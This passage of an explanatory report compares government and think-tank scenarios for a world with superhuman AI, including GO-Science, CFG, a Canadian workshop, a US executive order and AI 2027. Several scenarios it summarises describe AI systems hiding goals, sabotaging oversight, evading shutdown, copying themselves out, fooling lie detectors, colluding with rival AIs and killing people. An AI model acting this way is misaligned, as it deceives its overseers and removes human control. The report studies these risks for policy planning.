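- **Relevance.** CFG left out powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale. It said that this outcome was not unlikely, only less useful to policymakers. Someone who reads the scenarios without the method could easily conclude that such models always lead to disaster.

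CFG grouped what remained into about ten storylines and had 20 outside experts, none with direct ties to industry, criticise the drafts. The five resulting scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5-fold in the fastest.

Scenarios can also have alternative endings. CFG first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. After some experts argued that it could settle into a long standoff, CFG wrote both endings. Both share a beginning, so a reader can look for where they diverge and what decision would make the difference. GO-Science's scenarios are closer to snapshots of 2030, with a few notes on how each might develop by 2040.

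### What the rules admit and exclude

The 2030 horizon keeps the scenarios relevant to decisions that officials are making now, but it leaves very little time after superhuman AI arrives. That happens in only one GO-Science scenario, in 2029, so its main story covers about a year of life with superhuman AI. CFG's timelines continue to about 2032. Neither set of scenarios is long enough to show whether people end up as Hanson's retired investors or Moravec's aged parents.

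GO-Science also leaves out any policy response by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies in each scenario. In its 2023 work, GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. A scenario with mass unemployment therefore describes what might happen if the UK government doesn't act. Other governments do act in these scenarios, and CFG goes further by making an international agreement to restrict AI one of its nine questions.

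In 2023, GO-Science considered a scenario plausible if the experts it consulted generally felt it could happen. Some of these experts worked in government, but the scenarios did not have to match what officials already believed. GO-Science wanted them to be "stretching" and in some cases uncomfortable.

Even so, the test depends on what informed people can believe at the time. In 2023, the low extreme for capability was a system limited to "call and response". By June 2026, GO-Science described the leading systems as increasingly autonomous agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. The low extreme was therefore out of date more than three years before 2030. The experts of 2026 could be wrong about 2030 in the same way, especially about superintelligence, where they have the least experience to draw on.

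### Dator's four futures

Another way to check a set of scenarios is to ask what kinds of society it includes. The futurist Jim Dator, of the University of Hawaii, collected images of the future from official plans, political speeches, science fiction and opinion polls. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, sorts nearly all of them into four generic futures:

- **Growth:** the economy keeps expanding. Dator calls this the "official" view of all modern governments.
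- **Collapse:** society falls to a lower level of development or dies out, whatever the cause.
- **Discipline:** people accept limits and controls in order to live with scarcity or danger.
- **Transformation:** technology or new values change society so deeply that the old measures of success no longer apply.

Dator's categories describe the society that people live in after an event such as a singularity, so scenarios about superintelligence can fall under any of the four. Transformation seems the most obvious fit. *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2009) calls this type "high tech transformation", and *The Workflow as Medium* (Ackerman, 2025), a design study that applies the scheme to AI, gives the example of a society that people govern together with non-human intelligence. Kurzweil's merger with machines is also a transformation, but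 Hanson's em economy is growth carried to an extreme, and Bostrom's paper-clip maximiser ends in collapse. Discipline could take the form of Tegmark's gatekeeper, which stops people from building a superintelligence at all.

Unlike this list, GO-Science's five scenarios in 2026 include none in which society deliberately halts AI development. The ban on UK policy may be part of the reason, since governments would have to act to bring about a halt. CFG allows for a binding agreement and includes scenarios in which countries restrict development together.

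Dator would probably also say that both projects vary a single set of factors, whereas his four futures rest on different ideas of how the world works. He presents this as a difference in purpose and doesn't criticise the other approach. In his workshops, each group receives one future and has to work out how to live well in it, because "you can't leave it". The group then discusses how probable that future is and, separately, how much they would like it.

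### The dispute over probabilities

Dator says, without offering a calculation, that there is no "most likely scenario" and that all four futures are equally probable in the long run. Taken literally, this would put the chance of collapse at one in four, so it works better as a rule for giving each future equal attention. GO-Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work, and CFG considered adding them but decided against it.

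The main criticism of this practice is that vivid scenarios without probabilities mislead people. Each added detail makes a story less likely but easier to picture, and readers may mistake a story that is easy to picture for a likely one. If a story has six independent details, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Readers may also assume that five scenarios presented side by side are equally likely. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, warns that popular stories about AI can anchor people to extreme or misleading futures and crowd out more careful ones. The warning is about novels and films, and Avin thinks well of scenario workshops that are realistic and use good data. But a policy scenario is also a story, and a frightening one could have the same effect.

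Suppose a retraining scheme costs £1 billion and would prevent £10 billion of losses if AI caused mass unemployment, but would otherwise achieve nothing. On average, it is worth the cost only if the chance of mass unemployment is above 10%. A scenario can show what the scheme would do, but not whether the chance is that high.

Practitioners reply that nobody has reliable probabilities. GO-Science argues that with AI even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that more data or calculation won't remove this kind of uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, compares the problem with defence planning. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing how probable it is, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences.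 The report adds that a decision-maker can't tell from a 20% forecast whether a given action would change the figure.

It also makes more sense to put a probability on a single outcome, such as AI outperforming experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030, than on a whole scenario. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five scenarios, so the chance that any one of them comes true in every detail is close to zero, and the five chances need not add up to 100%.

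The practitioners' reply works well for deciding what to prepare for but less well for deciding how much to spend, although a rough estimate of probability is often enough. For example, the retraining scheme is worth funding whether one puts the chance of mass unemployment at 15% or 60%. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining scenarios with forecasts of what would follow from particular decisions. They also recommend agreeing in advance on signs that would make planners reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

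People who use scenarios without probabilities also make their own judgements. When the UK's health department adapted the 2026 set, it treated highly capable AI as a given and kept only the three scenarios that include it. It therefore gave the two slower futures no weight for its purposes, without stating a probability that anyone could question.

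## What have governments said about a world with superhuman AI?

In 2007, sixteen years before GO-Science built its first AI scenarios, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee published *Nanotechnology*, a 20-page study of engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. The study borrows a scheme that sorts future products into four generations, from stain-resistant clothing to devices that might repair damaged DNA inside the body. The committee added a possible fifth, headed "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)".

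The committee took the idea from Kurzweil and listed its assumptions: demand and competition keep driving technology forward, intelligent machines begin to make discoveries too complex for people, and technology can solve problems such as scarcity and disease, with or without human help. The committee wrongly claimed that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point of almost infinite growth, which is true only of hyperbolic curves.

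The committee said little about life after the singularity, except that society would be "incomparably different from what it is today". It was more specific about the years before, when it expected daily life to change more slowly than science because people and firms take time to adapt. Businesses, for example, had needed over a decade to get from replacing their typewriters to reorganising their supply chains around the internet. This forecast has held up better than the study's timetable, which had the DNA-repairing devices arriving between 2015 and 2020. The study was not a statement of American policy; the committee released it under the name of one member, Representative Jim Saxton, according to C-SPAN's *Joint Economic Committee*.

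### Five futures for 2030

The scenarios that GO-Science published in June 2026 cover people in much more detail. They are not government policy either, as a notice at the top states, but Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants departments to use them as a shared baseline for long-term planning. The key findings include a warning that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm if governments don't intervene.

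The scenarios consider three paths for AI capability by 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most of these tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. If progress accelerates, AI outperforms experts at almost all of them. GO-Science advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI as a threshold, because AI could transform society well before reaching it.

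The table gives three of the six scores, each out of 5. A high security score means AI mostly acts as intended and misuse is limited. A high displacement score means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Displacement | Human role in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | Office workers manage several AI agents, check on them from time to time and make the difficult judgements |
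| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | Much the same, but firms in the most exposed sectors lay off junior staff and some managers |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 2 | People direct teams of agents and stay involved in most tasks, and unemployment is stable |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 4 | People approve the main strategic decisions but overrule AI less and less, and half of those replaced find no new job |
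| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 5 | People formally approve decisions they struggle to understand, and half of those replaced find no new job |

In every scenario, people move from doing office work to supervising it. The scenarios differ in how many people still have supervisory jobs and how much their supervision achieves.

People can lose control of AI long before it becomes superhuman. AI systems are equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but in Open Frontier anyone can download and modify models that are nearly as good as the best. Criminals and hostile states use them to run cyberattacks that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system altogether, and some of these systems have gathered resources, coordinated vast numbers of copies of themselves and evaded shutdown.

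Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of AI capability, and comparing them shows more about work. In Augmented Growth, AI could already do most remote work, but people keep their jobs because law, custom and a shortage of computing power hold automation back, and because most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff. Real wages grow at rates last seen in the 2000s. The economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year.

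None of these protections is permanent, and GO-Science warns that they may cover fewer and fewer occupations after 2030. The shortage of computing power looks especially temporary, since the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. Workers in this scenario are also becoming more dependent on AI, as many lose skills they no longer practise and some can't do their jobs when the systems fail.

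In Transformation Economy, the protections fail early. An AI system costs much less than an employee who does the same job, and from 2029 most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Hiring of beginners collapses in many sectors while demand for experts holds up, so firms eventually run short of people to replace the experts who leave. Unemployment rises to recession levels. People who lose their jobs spend less, and much of the profit goes abroad, largely because two American companies supply nearly all the leading systems. Together, these effects cancel almost all the growth that Britain might have expected from such capable AI.

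### Take-Off

Take-Off is the only scenario with superhuman AI, which arrives in 2029. The leading systems have a large advantage over experts only in certain fields, such as software engineering and AI research, so they fall slightly short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The story runs as follows:

1. AI takes over the work of improving AI, and progress accelerates sharply, as Good expected.
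2. The leading American companies become part of a public-private partnership that controls access to the best systems. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind.
3. Each side fears that even a small lead would let the other disable its defences by cyberattack. Under this pressure, people dismiss safety concerns and give the leading system control over critical systems.
4. Training has accidentally given the leading system goals of its own, which are to resist human control and gain influence. It hides these goals and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy.
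5. Warning signs appear without changing anyone's mind. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. But the incidents look isolated, the repairs seem to work, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque to check.

People tolerate the risk partly because the same AI is extremely useful. It compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years, although new drugs still have to wait for clinical trials. Economic growth returns to the pace of the boom after the Second World War. But unemployment also rises above recession levels, though GO-Science gives no figure. Growth and high unemployment can coexist because a growing share of income goes to people who own assets, and their spending on luxuries, together with a boom in investment, keeps demand high.

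New jobs appear where the work needs dexterity, physical presence or human contact, or where regulation forbids automation. Some people earn a living by recording their screens for AI companies, which use the recordings to train AI on the few tasks it still can't do. Outside work, people talk to AI systems for hours a day and depend heavily on their advice. Some campaign for AI rights, others join mass protests against AI, and the purpose of education is in doubt.

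Managers still sign off the most important decisions. However, most people can no longer contribute much through mental work, and managers nearly always "rubber-stamp" recommendations that they struggle to understand. Even a diligent manager might do this. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time, a manager does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 10.8% of cases, made up of 9.9% where the system is right and 0.9% where the manager is. A manager who overrules the system will therefore be wrong eleven times out of twelve, and a sensible one would soon stop doing so.

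This calculation assumes that the system's mistakes are unintentional. In Take-Off, the system can choose when to give bad advice, and its good record makes people less likely to question that advice when it matters most. People therefore lose influence by rubber-stamping recommendations in Transformation Economy, but in Take-Off they also help a hostile system pursue its goals.

The speed of the change is open to question. In Take-Off, large companies are running with very few staff by 2030, about a year after the leading systems overtake human experts. The 2007 congressional study would suggest a longer delay, since firms took over a decade to reorganise around earlier computers. GO-Science partly answers this with what it calls "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that take over an employee's job as it stands, so the firm doesn't have to reorganise first. But many delays have other causes,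 such as legal liability and public distrust. GO-Science accepts that AI could be very capable but see only limited use, and that this would mean less unemployment.

### Take-Off in the 2030s

GO-Science describes its outlooks to 2040 as much more uncertain than the main stories. In the outlook that follows Take-Off, growth could reach unprecedented levels as AI speeds up invention. Without intervention, most of the gains would go to those who control computing infrastructure, energy and capital. They would live much as Hanson's retired investors do, but people with nothing to invest would gain little. A country's prosperity would likewise depend on how much of the AI and robotics industry it owns, and no longer on the talent or effort of its people.

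Robots would still lag behind office software because of cost, safety rules and disputes over liability. But large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely by 2040, which would remove the main remaining source of jobs. GO-Science describes this as a challenge to the social contract, under which people contribute their mental and physical labour in exchange for resources. Tax revenue could fall even while the economy grows, because governments collect much of it from wages.

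The outlook also includes catastrophe. To keep or extend its power, the leading system might persuade powerful people to help it, disrupt essential infrastructure or use its scientific abilities to cause harm. In the most extreme case, this could threaten human existence. Terrorists or other malicious people might also get hold of similar technology and use it to cause critical harm.

### No scenario with safe superhuman AI

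Take-Off has the highest capability score and the lowest security score of the five scenarios, so none of them shows superhuman AI that does what people want. AI in Take-Off is far more capable and far less secure than in Transformation Economy, while the two scenarios' scores on each of the other four factors differ by no more than one point. If a plan works in Transformation Economy but fails in Take-Off, officials can't tell whether it failed because of the AI's ability or its hostility.

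For example, an education ministry might want to know what schools should teach when AI outperforms experts at almost everything. Take-Off combines this question with an arms race and a system that deceives its operators. The ministry could easily conclude that its first task is to prevent such a world, which may be true but doesn't help it decide what schools should teach.

Pairing high capability with low security makes some sense, because GO-Science expects AI to become harder to evaluate as it becomes more capable, and a race leaves little time for checking. A frightening scenario also suits a set meant to stretch officials' thinking. But harder evaluation and a race would make safe superhuman AI less likely but still possible. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead developers to make great progress on safety before 2030. Similar incidents could have the same effect before superhuman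 AI arrives, unless the last stage of progress were too fast for anyone to respond.

The outlook for Transformation Economy comes closest to the missing scenario. In it, AI might take over all AI research in the 2030s and suddenly produce systems that vastly outperform experts at most cognitive tasks. GO-Science adds that "even if systems remain secure", people will probably become increasingly disempowered as they delegate more key decisions to AI. The calculation above shows how this could happen without deception, since each of the manager's decisions to trust the better adviser is reasonable by itself.

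According to this passage, technical safety doesn't prevent people from losing influence, which is an unusual claim for a government office to publish. The passage is only one sentence long and doesn't explain which decisions people would give up first, whether they could take them back, or whether they would mind. The kind of decision matters because handing over the choice of a supplier is a much smaller loss than handing over the choice of a government.

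### The Canadian exercise

A Canadian workshop in March 2025 considered superintelligence that people can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the one-day event in *AI National Security Scenarios*, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, published in 2026. CIGI held the workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The report doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the participants or of the Canadian government.

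The organisers built five scenarios for 2030 from three variables: how fast AI's capabilities grow, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers have systems close to the most advanced.

| Scenario | State of AI | Expected consequences |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Today's level, but easier to control | Rapid growth, with risks from misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, and mostly controllable | Economic transformation and gradual disempowerment |
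| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Exponential growth, with a risk of war between AI powers |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Exponential growth, with a risk of global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | At least one uncontrollable superintelligence | A threat to human existence |

Treating control as a separate variable fills part of the gap in the British set. In Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, the machines follow orders, and the danger comes from the people giving them. Hyperpower is close to Bostrom's singleton, and even closer to the outcome Tegmark calls the enslaved god. Everyone else's future then depends on who controls the system and whether anybody can restrain them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore recommend checks at several levels, so that no chief executive, national leader or country can use AI purely for their own advantage.

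The workshop placed gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence, in a world where AI hasn't reached AGI. GO-Science also describes people overruling AI less and less while the systems are still at an average human level. Both exercises rely on the judgement of invited experts, so their agreement shows that officials have heard this worry from several sources, but it doesn't show that anyone has measured the process.

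One recommendation on the human role is that governments identify areas where they may need to limit AI, such as nuclear launch decisions, critical infrastructure and personal companionship. They could also set a threshold for the share of tasks that machines take over. This would turn the customs that protect workers in Augmented Growth into deliberate policy. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list as a security risk the economic and military decline of a nation that adopts AI too slowly. A country that keeps people in charge of more decisions might fall behind others.

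They propose international cooperation, because each country gives up less by accepting a limit if its rivals accept it too. They recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process finds the global risk tolerable. They also want governments to prepare for the possibility that somebody builds such systems within five years, and they think it could take as little as one or two. The proposal depends on cooperation among all the governments with authority over the leading AI companies, above all the United States and China. If those two refuse, other countries can lay the foundations for an agreement, but they can't enforce one.

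### "Super intelligence" as an official word

In September 2026, the American government began using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States should stop saying "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new term at the Security Council the next day. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that Trump was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in most official communications.

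The order's definition of "Super Intelligence" includes machines that are not superhuman. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the term has the meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence. It covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. The White House has also applied the term to America.gov, a website where people can ask questions about government services. An American document about "super intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with superhuman machines, and the government's use of the term isn't evidence that it expects them.

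The order does contain some hopes for the future. Its opening section, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, describes systems that increasingly amplify human ingenuity and offer Americans "limitless opportunities". This resembles the Augmented Growth scenario, but without the laws, customs and shortages that keep people employed there. The section doesn't address what happens if the systems can work without the people whose ingenuity they amplify.

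On the same day, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies represented were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they act as intended, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or might break into other systems.
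2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the reports.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the voluntary accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves room for later legislation. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord followed incidents, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* observes that the new term appears only in the accord's title. None of the four commitments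 concerns jobs, income or which decisions people should keep for themselves.

Of the British scenarios, the accord would probably do the most good in Augmented Growth, where developers learn from dangerous incidents and repair their systems. It would do less in Take-Off, because all four layers depend on someone noticing that a system is misbehaving, and the leading system in that scenario is skilled at preventing this. In Transformation Economy, most systems would pass their audits because they do what their owners want, but people would still lose their jobs and much of their influence. The signatories promise confidence that "the technology is operating as intended", which is a narrower aim than keeping people in charge.

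The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, Trump said that whoever wins super intelligence wins, and that there would probably be no second place. Governments in Take-Off believe much the same, which leads them to dismiss safety concerns.

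Officials spent the next two months on institutions, rules and vocabulary. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence would lead the new body, which would include the vice president and the treasury secretary. A month later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, discussed the rules for building AI but did not describe plans for living with it. He promised that the government's task force would soon publish a list of all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies. According to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he hoped to give Americans confidence in the companies and feared that Congress might otherwise write a law that "could kill the industry".

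Trump meanwhile tried to extend the new term beyond the government. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order doesn't bind private companies and carries no penalties. Yet on 8 October Trump wrote that the White House regarded anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced in a post that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the post, which doesn't specify who would have to follow the rule.

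The legal definition may still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one. Arnold & Porter note that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. Only Congress can put a new definition into law. If Congress limited the term to systems that exceed human ability, that would restore the distinction the order removed, and officials would have to decide which machines qualify.

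## What do independent groups describe beyond the point where governments stop?

GO-Science's Take-Off story covers about a year of life with superhuman AI, then gives a brief and much less certain outlook to 2040. Two research groups outside government go further. The European think tank CFG continues one of its stories to 2196. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit directed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast called *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a recommendation called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The supplements to *Plan A* include rules for sharing out the galaxies.

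### CFG's take-off story

Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. In the one called Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data, and AI settles down as a useful everyday tool. In the one called Take-off, AI systems improve themselves until they far exceed people. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, tell that story year by year:

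1. In 2026, AI agents double the pace at which leading companies develop better algorithms. Overall progress speeds up only 1.5-fold, because the companies lack the computing power to run more experiments at once.
2. In 2027, agents triple the pace of research at FrontierAI, a fictional American company, and at UnboundAI, its Chinese rival. By September, researchers who suggest a new idea often hear that the system has already tested it.
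3. By summer 2028, tens of thousands of agents do nearly all the research at both companies. FrontierAI's staff call their collective system Pantheon.
4. FrontierAI releases Pantheon to the public in November 2028. Two months later, UnboundAI releases three versions of a superintelligent system called Sage and lets anyone download two of them.
5. By 2030, AI systems run whole organisations. People still hold the leadership posts, but their job is to approve what the AI recommends.

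Good's argument leaves out a delay in the first step. Faster researchers don't produce proportionally faster progress if they have to wait for computers. In CFG's story the delay is short because investors keep paying for new data centres.

The managers GO-Science describes approve recommendations because the system is usually right. Pantheon is also very good at persuading individuals. It shows a sceptical mathematician a proof built around a favourite technique, and it talks FrontierAI's chief executive into releasing it. Governments retrain people who have lost their jobs, but find that AI could take over many of the new jobs within a year. By summer 2029, unemployment has jumped in many countries where workers have little legal protection.

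In one of the story's endings, called the Cognitive Revolution, the AI systems remain broadly on people's side. By 2032 most countries pay a basic income, and most of the remaining jobs involve varied physical work or human contact. Carers, artists and mentors have high status, and their work is closer to community service than to employment. AI systems consult people regularly but no longer act only in human interests. Some have come to like hard mathematical problems, for instance, and occasionally use resources on them that people wanted for something else. Humanity finally agrees to slow down and decide what kind of future it wants.

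That decision may be less free than it sounds. Earlier in the same ending, Pantheon and Sage steer public debate and promote policies that prevent unrest, while their makers' entertainment businesses distract people from politics. Many people partly withdraw from civic life. When the worldwide discussion about the future begins, AI systems run that too. People living through it would struggle to tell whether humanity had reached the new consensus by itself.

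In the other ending, Loss of Control, the AI systems have only pretended to share human goals. In early 2032, drones the size of birds kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day, and their replacements all want to build robots as fast as possible. The AI systems also differ in their goals. To avoid a war among themselves, they agree to build a joint successor, Descendent, which will pursue a weighted compromise. They need six weeks to work out how to make it faithful to their goals, a problem that people had failed to solve for years.

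A few of Descendent's predecessors cared about people, so it leaves humans a set of enclaves with a combined area the size of North America. The inhabitants are healthy and comfortable, but they can't leave and have nothing to strive for. By 2196 only 220 million are left. If low birth rates alone caused the fall from today's roughly eight billion, the population halved about every 31 years, or roughly once a generation, as with Tegmark's robotic children. The enclaves closely resemble his zookeeper outcome.

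The two endings are identical until early 2030. Which one follows depends on whether the systems acquired the right goals during training years earlier, not on any human decision after that date. In 2027, a small team at FrontierAI suspects that the models are pretending, because their answers have become too perfect. But its lie detectors use older models as a baseline, and those may have learned the same deception. People in 2030 therefore can't tell which ending they are heading for. For an official, the useful part of the story is around 2027, when FrontierAI's executives dismiss the team's concerns and the government ignores a rival company's request to slow down.

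People can also lose control before superintelligence exists. In one ending of CFG's Arms Race scenario, the United States and China have automated so much of their command structures that retaliatory strikes launch within seconds, with minimal human oversight. In the other, the two countries settle into a standoff over secret AI systems, and many workers, expecting superintelligence, stop investing in their careers and spend more time with their families.

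### *AI 2027* and its record so far

*AI 2027* tells a similar story on a faster schedule. According to the summary Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the team based the scenario on trends, war games and expert feedback. They expected superhuman AI to have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its research during 2027 and finds signs that its newest system is working against it. A small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

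In the race ending, the committee keeps the system running. The system designs a successor loyal to itself, and the American and Chinese AIs make a deal. In 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. They later breed human-like creatures that sit in something like an office and happily approve whatever the machines do. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts the system down, and the company builds a safer line of AI that does become superintelligent. Most people then live well on government payments, but the committee controls the superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

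Rival AIs join forces against people in both *AI 2027* and *Loss of Control*, a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, while writing its own, so the agreement between the two isn't independent evidence that rival AIs would do this.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide by a Japanese consultant. If that pace held, something the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The blogger Scott Alexander credits the scenario with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026, but he co-wrote it and is hardly a neutral judge. These are good results for a detailed forecast, but they cover only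 the years before superhuman AI, so they are not evidence about whether a committee would keep using a suspect system or what a superintelligence would do with people.

The date in the title was also never the team's shared expectation. Hamamoto reports that when the writing began, Kokotajlo gave about even odds of things going that fast or faster. By the time the team finished, his median date for AGI was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. Many readers probably took "2027" for a central estimate.

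Sceptics have long argued that current methods will soon reach a limit. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's reply that people have named many such limits and developers have got past each one within a couple of years. He thinks the strongest remaining candidate is AI's need for far more data than people require, but that this matters less for automating AI research, which can generate its own data. CFG's Plateau scenario takes the opposite view of the data problem. The history Kokotajlo cites is a reason to doubt the next proposed limit, but it doesn't rule out a real one.

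### A slowdown by agreement

Both endings of *AI 2027* are disasters, and *AI 2040: Plan A* is the same group's answer to the question of what to do instead. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains the device behind it. The American government makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it realistically would, which includes trying to get the better of the United States. So the group recommends the policy, and predicts only what would follow if governments adopted it. Hamamoto, who compared several versions of the document, gives this sequence:

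1. In 2029 the United States proposes an end to the race, and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, inspectors check the declarations, and nobody may start a new training run. Existing AI systems stay in use, and most of the world joins the agreement by the end of the year.
2. In 2030 research resumes under common rules.
3. By 2035 AI matches or surpasses top human experts in every field, and governments stop any further increase in capability.
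4. Over the next five years, people and AI systems work on alignment, which becomes a proper science by about 2038.
5. In 2040 regulators begin to relax the limits, and a careful advance to superintelligence starts. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in about 2030.

China has its own reasons to accept. Its leaders too worry about unemployment and rogue AI, and because China is behind, an enforced draw suits them.

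The common rules rest on four principles. Governments buy time by slowing down whenever safety requires it. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Slower and more open research lets other companies and countries catch up, which spreads power more widely. The last principle, reversibility, addresses the risk that chips would pile up during the pause. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo's warning that if the agreement then collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

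The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily attack them. If the agreement failed, each side would lose its new machines, and the balance would return to roughly what it was before. The plan depends on both governments accepting a permanent threat to some of their most valuable property.

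Verification is the best-developed part of the plan. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. According to the plan, each side will be confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Alexander uses 1.5% and reports the group's estimate that a secret project with that much would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The agreement therefore has to achieve its purpose within about a decade. It might not last longer than that anyway, as the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

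### Work and income in Plan A

Plan A describes life without work in more detail than any government scenario. In this scenario, AI systems and robots do about 20% of all work in 2032, weighted by economic value, and about 85% in 2035. Economic output grows by about 50% in 2032. In the version that Kokotajlo discussed in July 2026, 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. In the version that Hamamoto consulted in October, the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038.

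A "citizen's dividend" replaces wages. Governments limit the number of AI chips and robots and charge for permits to use them, and most of the American revenue goes to American adults in equal shares. Each receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. The launch version projected payments of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, which shows how sensitive the figures are to the group's economic model.

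The later figure, $1 million a year for each of about 265 million American adults, would cost about $265 trillion a year, or eight to nine times the country's present output. At one doubling a year, the fastest growth the plan allows, the economy would take just over three years to become that large. The dividend is therefore only as plausible as the growth. It would also buy less of some things than its size would imply. Automation makes goods and mental work very cheap, but nobody can make more land, so its price rises.

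People outside the United States receive far less. Their average dividend is $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, so the American payment grows from about 38 to about 111 times theirs. The group considers this unfair and includes it as a concession to political reality. GO-Science's point that prosperity would depend on owning part of the AI industry applies here to whole nations, even though the group recommends this future.

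Kokotajlo is confident about the material side of this life. Robots build new apartment blocks, goods cost very little, and everyone feels rich compared with ten years earlier. He finds the social side much harder to predict. He expects today's political factions to break up and new ideologies to form, many around ideas that AI systems have discovered. Social change would still be slower than technical change, because people would go on thinking at their usual speed. Alexander describes AI advisers and forecasting tools that voters, politicians and journalists consult about the effects of a policy, and the plan relies on these to make bold legislation possible. People who learn to trust such advisers are also closer to letting them decide.

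### Handing over control

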